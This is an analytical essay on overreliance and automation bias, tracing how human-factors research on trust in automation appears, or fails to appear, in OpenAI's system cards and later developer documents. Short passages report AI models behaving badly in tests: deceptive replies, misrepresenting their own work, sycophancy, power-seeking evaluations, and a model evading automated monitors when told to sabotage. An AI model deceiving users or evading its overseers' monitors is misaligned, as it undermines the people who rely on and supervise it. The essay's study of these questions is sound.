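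The framework's only note on supervising AI that acts by itself is that the risk is higher when the system can act before the user can review what it will do. That user has no answer to accept or reject. She is more like a pilot watching an autopilot than a doctor reading a recommendation, so the monitoring research that the framework mostly leaves out would be especially useful here.

### The research behind the later documents

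The 2024 review cites almost nothing published before 2022. The few exceptions are mostly works on the psychology of reasoning and judgement, such as Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. It cites nothing by Lee and See, Parasuraman or Mosier. Its link to aviation is the article by Sellen and Horvitz, which draws lessons from aviation for AI assistants.

The framework lists three of Microsoft's own reports and 25 papers, the oldest of which is from 2019. Two of the papers, a review of shared mental models in teams of people and AI and a study of what users expect from image classifiers, appeared in human-factors publications. The framework, too, lists nothing by Lee and See, Parasuraman or Mosier. Microsoft calls the list a selection and directs readers to the 2022 review for wider research, so older studies may have influenced the framework indirectly.

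The 2024 definition compares users' view of the system with their view of themselves. Lee and Moray made a similar comparison in 1994, when they found that people's choice between automatic and manual control depended on both trust and self-confidence. Passi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper and their own 2022 review for the definition, but not Lee and Moray.

Older experiments also give product teams more reason to doubt that warning labels work. In Skitka's experiments, neither a general warning nor the word "Verify" beside every directive stopped students from following wrong directives. Users may likewise know that AI content can be incorrect and still accept the answer in front of them.

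## Did the GPT-4 system card draw on this research or restate it?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months after Passi and Vorvoreanu published their review for Microsoft. The *GPT-4 System Card* covers twelve kinds of risk and discusses overreliance in section 2.13, which is about a page long. Most of the section's warnings are similar to points made in the earlier aviation and clinical studies.

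That does not prove that OpenAI used those studies, because a company can repeat a field's conclusions, or arrive at them by itself. Four questions help to tell the difference:

- Does OpenAI cite the research for its claims?
- Does it use the field's concepts, such as the distinction between trust and reliance?
- Do the field's less obvious findings shape the text?
- Do the field's methods shape how OpenAI tested the model or protects users?

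The questions about findings and methods are the most useful. Even people who haven't read the research might expect trust in a system to make users check it less, but few would guess that telling users to check makes little difference. We can't establish from any of the questions what OpenAI's staff had read, because the staff may have known Lee and See's work and left it out.

### One citation

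The only source OpenAI cites in Section 2.13 is the Microsoft review, number 96 in the card's list. OpenAI cites it for the claim that users are less likely to challenge or verify answers as mistakes become harder to detect and general trust in the model grows. OpenAI gives no page number and does not say which of the review's 60 or so papers support the claim.

None of the card's 105 references is a study of aviation, clinical aids or trust in automation. (*GPT-4 System Card by OpenAI*, a post on the company's community forum, counted 103 references in the version of 15 March 2023, which OpenAI has since revised.) Other parts of the card have many more citations than section 2.13. OpenAI cites 16 works on risky emergent behaviour, such as a model seeking power, and ten on economic effects.

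The table compares the card's main claims about overreliance with findings from earlier studies. Even where a claim resembles a finding, OpenAI may not have taken it from that study.

| OpenAI's claim | Earlier finding it resembles | Source OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|
| Users who trust the model may not watch for errors | People monitored a plant controller less when they trusted it (Muir and Moray) | None |
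| Users check less as errors get harder to spot and trust grows | Complacency is likelier with reliable systems (Parasuraman and Manzey); automation bias occurs when output is hard to check (Lyell and Coiera) | Passi and Vorvoreanu |
| Users who lack expertise find mistakes hard to identify | People new to a task were more likely to follow wrong advice (Goddard) | None |
| Dependence may prevent people from gaining skills, or cost them skills they have | Operators of automated plants get out of practice (Bainbridge) | None |
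| Users may pay less attention to hedges and refusals over time | Operators learn to ignore alarms that are usually false (Parasuraman and Riley) | None |
| Hedging may itself build trust and lead to overreliance | No close match; in one study Goddard cites, updated confidence ratings made reliance more appropriate | OpenAI's own "early studies", without details |

OpenAI therefore cites an outside source for one claim in six. It presents several of the others as possibilities, which need less support than firm statements, but a reader still cannot tell which of them researchers have tested.

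### Concepts

OpenAI writes that overreliance occurs when "users excessively trust and depend on the model", which can lead to unnoticed mistakes and inadequate oversight. The review it cites, by Passi and Vorvoreanu, defines overreliance differently, as users starting to accept incorrect outputs. Mistakes are only a possible result under OpenAI's definition, so a user could overrely on GPT-4 before it had given her a wrong answer.

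OpenAI's definition also blurs Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, which matters when choosing a remedy. A lawyer may submit a court case that a model invented because he trusts the model too much and believes it never invents cases. He needs to learn that it does. Another lawyer may know this, and so not trust the model too much, but still submit an invented case because she has only 20 minutes to file a brief. She needs more time or a quicker way to check.

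OpenAI allows for other causes, writing that users may also fail to provide the oversight that a particular use requires, or may use the model in fields they don't know well. The lawyer with the deadline would be an example of inadequate oversight, but OpenAI does not explain why such failures happen. It leaves out the explanation that Jovchevski and colleagues trace to Mosier and Skitka, that people follow an aid to save effort.

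Section 2.13 uses little of the older vocabulary and does not mention complacency, automation bias, or omission and commission errors. BetaNews' *The real risks of OpenAI's GPT-4* lists the card's risks but changes "overreliance" back to "automation bias". The change is understandable, but "automation bias" is too narrow, since OpenAI's term also covers people who do not check the output at all.

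The system card does contain one concept from the research, the distinction between overreliance and underreliance. OpenAI says it changed the model to address both, and mentions that GPT-4 is better at inferring what users want without elaborate instructions. That improvement might win back people who had given up on earlier models, but it would not help them judge which answers to accept.

### Findings that are harder to guess

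Parts of section 2.13 go beyond common sense. OpenAI made GPT-4 refuse more of the requests that break its content policy and fewer of the safe ones, partly so that users would not learn to disregard refusals. The reasoning resembles Parasuraman and Riley's point about false alarms. The change has a limited effect on overreliance, however, because these refusals protect people from harmful content, such as instructions for an attack, and do little to reveal mistakes in the answers GPT-4 does give.

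OpenAI's most surprising claim is that hedging may encourage overreliance, because users trust a model that seems cautious. Lee and See's account makes this plausible, since a model that admits doubt may appear to work carefully. OpenAI adds that GPT-4 does not always admit its limitations accurately. If so, a user who assumes an unhedged answer is safe could make much the same mistake as a radiologist who trusts an unmarked film.

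OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also found that, after the first stage of training, the confidence GPT-4 assigned to its answers on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often they were right. Later training, which made the model more helpful and safer, weakened this match. Users do not normally see these confidence figures, but a model whose confidence is a poorer guide to its accuracy probably has less basis for useful hedging.

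The GPT-4 system card leaves out several of the field's less obvious findings. OpenAI does not mention that competing tasks lead people to check less, and it warns about users who lack expertise but not about experts.

The GPT-4 system card also recommends that developers tell users it is important to evaluate outputs critically. It does not mention that such reminders had little effect in Skitka's experiments.

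### Methods

OpenAI did not publish an experiment on overreliance in the card. The card does not report how often people accepted GPT-4's wrong answers, how often they checked, or how they would have done without the model. The technical report credits Pamela Mishkin as lead for "economic impact & overreliance evaluations", so OpenAI evidently did some work on the subject. That work may be the "early studies" on hedging, but OpenAI does not say who took part, what they did or how large the effect was.

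The system card reports other tests in more detail. To assess power-seeking, OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to an outside research group, the Alignment Research Center, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The card describes some of the tasks, the result (the model was ineffective) and the main limitations, such as the group's lack of access to the final version. OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good track records to assess whether the release would speed up competition between AI developers.

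OpenAI already had much of the material for a basic experiment on overreliance. It tested GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions paired with wrong answers that sound appealing. It could have shown people some of the model's right and wrong answers to such questions and counted how many of each they accepted. A second group could have answered the questions without the model, as half of Skitka's students worked without an aid.

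In another test, OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts from users and had human raters judge whether different models' answers were what the user would have wanted. The raters preferred GPT-4's answer to an earlier model's on 70.2% of the prompts. This measures how much people like the answers, and they may like an answer that is wrong.

The safeguards also draw little on the field's experiments. OpenAI lists documentation and hedging as existing safeguards and writes that reducing overreliance depends especially on developers who build products with its models. It asks them to document what their systems can and cannot do and to avoid implying that the model is human. Lee and See gave similar advice in 2004 but also recommended showing users an aid's past performance. OpenAI had reason to apply such advice itself, because it runs ChatGPT and controls what ChatGPT users see.

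### Do errors become more dangerous as models become more truthful?

OpenAI writes in section 2.2 of the card, on hallucinations, that made-up content can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who find the model right about subjects they know come to trust it and may then believe it when it is wrong. OpenAI cites no source for this argument, though it resembles Bainbridge's about reliable automation.

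Whether the claim is true depends on what "more dangerous" means. Suppose a user catches 60% of a weaker model's errors but only 30% of a better model's, because she has come to trust it.

| For every 100 questions | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong answers the user catches | 12 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answers that slip through | 8 | 3.5 |
| Chance that a given error slips through | 40% | 70% |

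The user is more likely to miss any given error from the better model, but she misses fewer errors in total. She is safer with it if she asks the same number of questions and the stakes do not change.

In this example, no amount of carelessness could reverse the result. If she stopped checking altogether, five errors would slip through, which is still fewer than eight. In general, if *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *d* is the share of errors that the user catches, the share of answers that are wrong and slip through is

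*e*(1 − *d*).

Users can miss more errors with a better model only if its error rate is higher than the old rate of missed errors, which here is 8%. If the error rate had fallen only to 10% and the user caught one error in ten, the rate of missed errors would have risen to 9%.

Greater use or higher stakes could also cancel the improvement. The user would miss as many errors as before if she asked the better model about 229 questions for every 100 she used to ask. With the same number of questions, she would suffer as much harm as before if each missed error did about 2.3 times as much damage. Either could happen if she starts using the model for decisions she would not have trusted to the old one. OpenAI seems to have been thinking of greater use when it wrote that overreliance probably increases with a model's "capability and reach".

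OpenAI's explanation suggests another way the danger could grow. Suppose the weaker model is wrong 20% of the time on every subject, while the better one is wrong 2% of the time on subjects the user knows and 18% of the time on subjects she doesn't. She judges the better model by the subjects she knows, so she again catches 30% of its errors on every subject, instead of 60%.

| Errors that slip through per 100 questions | Familiar subjects | Unfamiliar subjects | Total |
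|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, half the questions on each | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Better model, half the questions on each | 0.7 | 6.3 | 7 |
| Better model, three quarters on unfamiliar subjects | 0.35 | 9.45 | 9.8 |

With an even mix of questions, she misses fewer errors in total but more on the subjects where she most needs help. If trust also leads her to ask more about unfamiliar subjects, she misses more errors in total than before, even though the model is now wrong on 14% of her questions instead of 20%. Lee and See would say her trust has poor resolution.

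OpenAI's claim is therefore possible, but it does not follow from greater truthfulness alone. To test it for GPT-4, OpenAI would have needed to measure how many errors users caught, on which subjects, and what harm the missed errors did. The card's figures cover only the model's accuracy. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding information that was missing from a text it was given.

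### What OpenAI had written before

OpenAI had warned about overreliance before the Microsoft review came out. In July 2021, Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced Codex, a model that writes computer programs, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They called overreliance one of the key risks, because Codex could suggest code that looked right but did not do what the user intended. They thought novice programmers might be particularly affected.

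Chen and colleagues also expected "automation bias", a term they used without citing a source, to become harder to guard against as models improved. Codex solved only 28.8% of their test problems at the first attempt, so anyone who used it for similar problems would have seen it fail often and had good reason to check its work. A better model fails less often, so its users have fewer reminders to check. OpenAI raised the same concern about hallucinations in 2023.

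They were also more cautious about remedies than OpenAI was in the GPT-4 card. They wrote that reminding users of a model's limitations in its documentation was simple in principle, but that researchers would have to investigate how to keep people vigilant across different levels of experience, interface designs and tasks. Human-factors researchers had been doing this kind of work since the 1990s. In the GPT-4 card, less than two years after they wrote this, OpenAI listed documentation among its existing safeguards without reporting whether it kept anyone vigilant.

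OpenAI cited the clinical research directly in December 2021, in *WebGPT*, which describes a model that searched the web and gave sources for its answers. *WebGPT* notes that the sources made the answers seem more authoritative and that this, combined with automation bias, could lead to overreliance. For automation bias, it cites Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of clinical studies. The GPT-4 card cites OpenAI's announcement of WebGPT, but only as an example of how people use language models.

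*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin et al., July 2022) applied a method from safety engineering to Codex. Analysts list possible hazards, rate the severity and probability of each, choose controls, and then rate the hazards again. None of the paper's three worked examples is about overreliance, so readers cannot see how serious a risk the analysts considered it.

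Khlaaf and colleagues described the risk more precisely than OpenAI later did in the GPT-4 card. They were concerned that developers who relied on Codex to write documentation or comments would miss safety details they would have noticed when working by hand, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel". This is close to an omission error, and Skitka made the same comparison with manual work through her unaided students.

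They also proposed more specific safeguards. The interface could highlight code that the model had written, or add a delay between requests so that users would review the code before asking for more. Such a delay is a mild form of cognitive forcing. OpenAI mentions neither idea in section 2.13, although both could be adapted to a chat product. The paper's 35 references include works on safety engineering and the US military's standard for system safety, but no study of automation bias or trust in automation.

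### Is one review enough?

There is a good case that OpenAI used the research normally. A system card has to describe many risks to readers who are mostly not specialists, and a literature review lets others cite one source instof 60 separate papers. OpenAI chose a recent review written for people who build AI products, and cited it for the claim in section 2.13 that most needed support. It also said that the card was not comprehensive.

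It would also be unfair to expect OpenAI to have copied the older experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models' conversational form, complex answers and many uses complicate the traditional ways of measuring and reducing overreliance.

This explains why OpenAI might not have measured every form of overreliance, but not why it published no measurements at all. It was already testing the model on questions with a single correct answer, and could have used such questions to measure at least some overreliance. The card's format doesn't explain the lack of sources either, since other parts of the card cite many.

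The opposing view is that OpenAI kept the research's conclusions but left out the distinctions and methods that made them useful. A developer can learn from Section 2.13 that people may trust GPT-4 too much, but not how to find out whether her own users miss errors because they believe the model, are busy, or find checking too hard. Each cause needs a different remedy, and she cannot choose one without watching people use her product.

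Some of this loss may have happened before OpenAI wrote the card. Passi and Vorvoreanu were summarising other people's work, and anyone who summarises a summary is likely to keep its general conclusions and drop the conditions under which they hold. OpenAI could have recovered those conditions from the original studies, but nothing in section 2.13 suggests that it consulted them.

The defence of OpenAI is adequate on citation. The criticism is stronger on concepts and methods, because even a short section could have separated trust from reliance and reported one acceptance rate. The less obvious findings are harder to judge. OpenAI's warnings about hedging and users' fading attention are thoughtful, but they are weak evidence that it drew on other people's research, because it either credits them to its own studies or gives no source.

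### Could OpenAI have rediscovered the findings?

OpenAI's staff may have worked out some of these ideas themselves, although both views assume that the ideas came from earlier research. People who test a chatbot every day will probably notice that they check it less when it is usually right. The Codex paper came out 11 months before the Microsoft review, so the review cannot have been the original source of OpenAI's concern about novices, vigilance and improving models.

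Ideas also seem to have passed from one OpenAI document to the next. Mishkin and Gretchen Krueger co-authored both the Codex paper and the hazard analysis. For GPT-4, Mishkin led the overreliance evaluations and Krueger was one of the system card's leads. Heidy Khlaaf, who co-authored both earlier papers, and Jacob Hilton, who co-authored the WebGPT announcement, commented on drafts of the card. Section 2.13 may therefore draw more on OpenAI's earlier work than on the one source it cites, although the overlap in staff does not prove who contributed which idea.

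OpenAI probably did not rediscover these ideas entirely on its own. Chen and colleagues put "automation bias" in quotation marks, as people do with a borrowed term, and OpenAI cited Goddard's review five months later, so at least some of its researchers knew the field existed. They may have learned its main ideas without studying the experiments, which would explain why the conclusions in the GPT-4 card are familiar but the field's methods are missing.

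The claim about hedging is the most likely to be OpenAI's own finding, since nothing in the older studies closely matches it. If OpenAI published the early studies behind this claim, other researchers could see whether OpenAI measured what people did with the answers or only asked them how much they trusted the model.

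## What have later system cards said about overreliance?

In its system cards since GPT-4, OpenAI has increasingly used "reliance" to mean emotional attachment to a chatbot. It has also published more detailed tests of how often its models are wrong or misleading. Neither the tests for attachment nor the tests for errors show how often people accept wrong answers.

### GPT-4o and miscalibrated trust

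OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that can hold a spoken conversation and reply in about a third of a second, roughly as fast as a person. OpenAI warned that a lifelike voice might make the model's factual errors more harmful by "leading to increasingly miscalibrated trust". Lee and See had raised the same concern about conversational voices in 2004.

OpenAI cites two works for this warning, a 2024 paper on how the quality of a synthetic voice affects people's decisions and a chapter from a handbook of research on trust. The warning therefore has better support than most warnings in the GPT-4 card. But none of the GPT-4o card's 60 references is a study of automation bias, and OpenAI doesn't use that term or "complacency" in the card.

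OpenAI writes that a model's ability to complete tasks for users and remember details about them creates the potential for "over-reliance and dependence". Someone who hands more work to such a model might well check less of it, which is the older meaning of overreliance. However, OpenAI cites a study of whether people become psychologically dependent on chatbots they treat as friends or lovers. In the card's conclusion, it lists "emotional overreliance" as a subject for further research.

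OpenAI's evidence of attachment came from early testing by its staff and by red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave. Some testers used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI does not report how many did so, and a tester whose access was about to end might have been joking. OpenAI called these cases apparently benign and recommended studying the effects over longer periods.

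OpenAI could have tested the claim about voice more directly by giving one group spoken answers and another group the same answers as text, then counting how many wrong answers each group accepted. It did test the model with 27 different human voices, but only to check whether the model worked equally well for speakers with different accents.

### Sycophancy in GPT-5

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained GPT-5 to avoid this by scoring its replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal.

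On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In an early comparison on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are relative changes, so without the starting rates, a 75% fall could mean a drop from 40% of replies to 10%, or from 4% to 1%.

Sycophancy is different from overreliance but can contribute to it, because a sycophantic model will probably agree with a user who asks it to confirm her opinion. Some measures of overreliance would miss the resulting harm. Suppose a user wrongly believes that two medicines are safe to take together, and the model agrees, which may stop her from asking a pharmacist. A researcher who counts accepted wrong answers would record an error, but one who counts only changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one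 would not, because she was wrong before she asked.

Less sycophancy is an improvement only when the model is right to disagree. A model that never changed its answer when challenged would also stand by its mistakes after users had correctly pointed them out.

In the same part of the card, OpenAI names emotional dependency as a related concern. The company writes that such dependency is hard to measure, partly because it seems to be rare, and that it was consulting clinicians and researchers in human-computer interaction, a field close to human factors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so even a problem that affected one user in 1,000 would affect at least 700,000 people.

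Microsoft's red team also tested GPT-5, using more than 70 internal experts and nearly a million automated conversations. OpenAI lists the kinds of harm the team looked for, including emotional dependency and harmful advice. The list does not include users accepting wrong answers, although Microsoft had published its framework on that subject the same year.

### Emotional reliance becomes a standard test

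In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of "emotional reliance", in which a language model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The August version of ChatGPT's default model complied in 50.7% of cases, and the October version in 97.6%.

The improvement is probably real, since OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, but the figures may overstate it. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of conversations, but not the same ones. The first model would score zero on a test made up of its own failures, and the second would score almost perfectly, although the two are equally good overall.

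The addendum also shows why emotional reliance should be kept separate from overreliance on wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the October version answered 44% correctly, down from 46%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These differences are small and may be due to chance. Still, a reader who treated the emotional reliance score as a measure of all overreliance would conclude that the problem had almost disappeared, even though the model was giving at least as many wrong answers as before.

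With GPT-5.1, OpenAI confirmed that emotional reliance was now one of the basic safety tests it runs before a release, and it began measuring emotional reliance in live conversations too. OpenAI explains that live measurements can show how common a problem is, while its fixed tests use near-worst-case conversations, which are often very long and contain bad replies from earlier models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another version of the test, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and try to draw it into bad replies. OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. Separate tests cover emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI writes that its models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age.

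Anthropic covers similar subjects for its Claude models. It investigated sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.5 and listed "user wellbeing" among its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. It reported that Claude Opus 5's results on user wellbeing and several other subjects were comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8.

| System card | Subjects related to reliance | Evidence or measurement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Miscalibrated trust, over-reliance, emotional reliance | Remarks by testers |
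| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Sycophancy, emotional dependency | Scores for sycophantic replies |
| GPT-5 addendum (October 2025) | Emotional reliance | Share of replies that follow policy |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Emotional reliance | Share of replies that follow policy, early live measurements |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Sycophancy | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | User wellbeing, honesty | Tests of the model's behaviour |
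| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | User wellbeing | Comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Emotional reliance | Share of messages that follow policy, with simulated users |

Everything in the last column concerns model behavior, except for the testers' remarks about GPT-4o. Examining a model's behavior is a reasonable way to find out whether it encourages attachment, but cannot show whether anyone becomes attached. Simulated users have no real relationships to neglect, and a real user might grow dependent on a model even if its every reply follows the policy.

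Emotional reliance may have become the usual subject partly because it is easier to test automatically. A developer can write a rule against replies that discourage someone from seeing friends, then have another model check thousands of replies for violations. Overreliance on wrong answers is harder to test this way because it depends on what the user does next.

### Accuracy scores and what users do

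Developers measure factual accuracy in great detail. This matters for overreliance because users can accept a wrong answer only if the model gives one. The GPT-5 card, for example, reports SimpleQA results for two small models. OpenAI gives the rates of right and wrong answers, and the last column is calculated from them by subtraction.

| For every 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
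| o4-mini (older model) | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The newer model is no more likely to answer correctly than the older one, but it declines to answer about half the questions. A user who believed every answer would accept 26 wrong ones instead of 75.

Even so, the scores do not measure how careful real users are with either model, or what users do about the 52 questions without an answer. Some might look the answers up, while others might keep asking until the model guesses. Calibration scores have the same limitation, because users may ignore the confidence a model states.

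OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in the GPT-4o card, noting that medical exam questions measure a model's clinical knowledge, not its usefulness in real clinical work. GPT-4o answered 89% of one set of these questions correctly, up from 78% for the previous model.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI adjusts its health scores for answer length, because a long answer has more chances to earn marks. The adjustment lowers Astra's score on clinicians' questions from 68.2 to 64.7. Users may also overrate long answers, and adjusting the score does not change that. Passi and colleagues' 2024 review found that people often take a long answer as a sign of accuracy.

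OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations in which users had reported a factual error, checking whether it repeated that error or made any others. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both counts. But overreliance concerns errors that users don't notice, and those would never enter the collection through a user's report.

The same data could provide a rough measure of how often users catch mistakes. OpenAI already uses a model with web access to find factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. It could check a random sample of conversations this way and calculate what share of the errors users had reported. The result would underestimate how often users notice mistakes, because many people who notice one don't report it. A fall in the share from one model to the next might still be a useful warning, provided that users had not become less willing to report errors.

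Tests for deception are more closely connected to overreliance than most accuracy scores. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, its older model o3 gave a deceptive reply 87% of the time, and GPT-5-thinking did so 9% of the time. A model's false claims about its own work can be worse. If a model claims to have tested a program when it has not, a user who believes the claim has little reason to run the test herself. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that a model interferes with people's ability to supervise it when it misrepresents its work.

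### When the model acts and a person approves

GPT-6 Astra can also carry out tasks as an agent, such as sending messages and making purchases. OpenAI gives it a policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. In workplace tests designed to cause mistakes, Astra produced an unintended result, such as an unauthorised transaction or leaked data, in 3.4% of cases without the policy and 3.0% with it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy lowered the rate from 18.8% to 8.0%.

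Requiring users to approve an agent's actions protects them only if they refuse bad requests. A user who has approved 200 sensible purchases may approve the next one without reading it, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model would predict. The test results describe the agent's behaviour, so they cannot show how often users would approve a bad request.

OpenAI's own staff face a similar problem. Inside the company, automated monitors check Astra's tool use and page people who can stop it. Those people could make an omission error if they took the absence of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The company takes this finding seriously, but also reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

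### Tests with people

OpenAI has tested its models on people for other purposes. For the GPT-4o card, it surveyed more than 3,800 people to measure how much the model's voice could change their political opinions. Recordings of the model had 78% of the effect of recordings of a human, and conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, little of the effect remained.

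This experiment was large and included a human comparison and a follow-up, so OpenAI was able to run such studies. But it measured persuasion, which is different from overreliance. The question of which party to support has no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether participants accepted errors.

Another experiment in the same card came closer. OpenAI had biology experts and novices answer questions relevant to making a biological weapon, and randomly assigned them to use only the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model helped, so it reported how many answers were right in each group.

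That design has the main parts of Skitka's student experiment, including a group without the aid. To estimate overreliance, OpenAI would also have needed to identify the questions on which GPT-4o misled people and compare their answers with the internet group's. This would have taken more work than in Skitka's experiment, where every aided student received the same wrong directives. Each participant asked GPT-4o different questions, so researchers would have had to read the conversations to find its errors.

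The live test of sycophancy in GPT-5 also involved real users, but OpenAI scored the model's replies and not what people did after reading them. OpenAI does track when users switch models and which replies they prefer, and it uses this data to help train the router that decides which model answers a ChatGPT request. But users may prefer a reply that is wrong, so preferences alone are a poor guide to whether people rely on the model appropriately.

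### Two documents that name automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, reviews the evidence on AI risks to inform governments. Unlike the GPT-4o card, it uses the term "automation bias" and cites research on it directly. Bengio and colleagues discuss the reliability of AI systems in the category of malfunctions and risks to human autonomy in the category of systemic risks, so they treat a model's errors separately from AI's effects on its users.

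Developers have had the chance to read this material, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the report's industry reviewers. Gretchen Krueger, one of the leads of the GPT-4 card, also reviewed it informally. Comparing the report with system cards is not entirely fair, however, because more than 100 experts contributed to it and their task was to review research, whereas a developer writes a card to describe one model.

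The European Union's AI Act also names automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much. The requirement is welcome, but awareness may not be enough, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about errors caused by automation bias did not reduce their omission errors.

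Article 14 does not apply yet because the EU postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so the article would not normally cover a lawyer who asks one for earlier cases.

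### What developers do outside their system cards

A system card describes a model at release, but reliance also depends on the product around the model and on how people's habits change, so some relevant work appears outside system cards. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had begun reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

Developers also publish documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which the Astra card refers to on the treatment of teenagers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers reliance on the model for tasks and for emotional support. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A programmer who only needs working code may be happy to let Claude write it, while a student who wants to learn programming may not. This standard helps a person decide which tasks to hand over,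 but not which answers to check.

OpenAI has also studied ChatGPT's emotional effects. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 participants. The trial measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence, but not how often participants accepted wrong answers.

Frequent releases make it difficult to include long studies in a system card. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than 11 weeks later. A study of whether people check a model's output less after six months would describe a model that OpenAI had already replaced. This is a good reason not to demand a new long-term study for every card, but a weaker reason to leave out short experiments. A developer could repeat the same short experiment with each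 model to see whether users were becoming more or less careful.

An OpenAI researcher co-authored Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 paper, which argues that developers should measure overreliance.

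## Do the older findings hold for people who use language models?

Several experiments since 2024 have found that people follow wrong advice from language models, much as pilots and clinicians did with older aids. Researchers have less evidence about what happens when a model leaves something out, when its user is busy with another task, or when it has given good answers for months. Warnings about these situations still depend mostly on research into older systems.

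### When the user has to ask

People who use a language model in a chat window decide when to ask it for advice. Skitka's aid, by contrast, announced events whether or not the students wanted help, and the mammogram program marked every film.

The older findings about false alarms are less relevant to chatbots. Operators learn to ignore an alarm that keeps interrupting them for nothing, but a chatbot rarely interrupts anyone. Omission errors can still happen, as when a model's list leaves out a risky clause and the lawyer misses it too. A lawyer may also miss a clause because she never thought to ask the model about the contract. We can learn little about this second kind of error from the older monitoring experiments, because their aids watched for problems all the time.

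How the user words the question can also change the advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models a set of statistics about companies' use of generative AI, which showed a correlation but could not establish its cause. The models pointed out this limitation in 92% to 100% of trials when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when prompted for practical advice based on the same statistics. A manager deciding what to do would therefore get fewer warnings than a researcher studying the numbers, although the manager is more likely to act on the answer.

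Asking the models to reconsider cause and effect brought back the warnings in 71% to 100% of cases. But users will ask only if they suspect a problem. Okumura tested no human users, so it is unclear how many would have noticed the missing warnings.

### Wrong answers to short puzzles

The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested people on puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

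In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and 121 had no chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation either way.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

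People ignored the chatbot on nearly half of the questions, and these scores include those questions. When people consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own. Comparison with the group that had no chatbot is fairer. People answered wrongly 54.2% of the time without it and 68.5% of the time when it was available and wrong, a relative increase of 26%. Goddard's pooled estimate for older clinical aids was also 26%. The match must be partly luck, since the tasks were different, but both results suggest that people would have made most of these errors anyway.

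People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. This fits Lee and See's account of the problem of missing feedback.

In Shaw and Nave's first and second experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Muir and Moray had found a similar link between trust and reliance in their pasteurising plant. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected people's trust.

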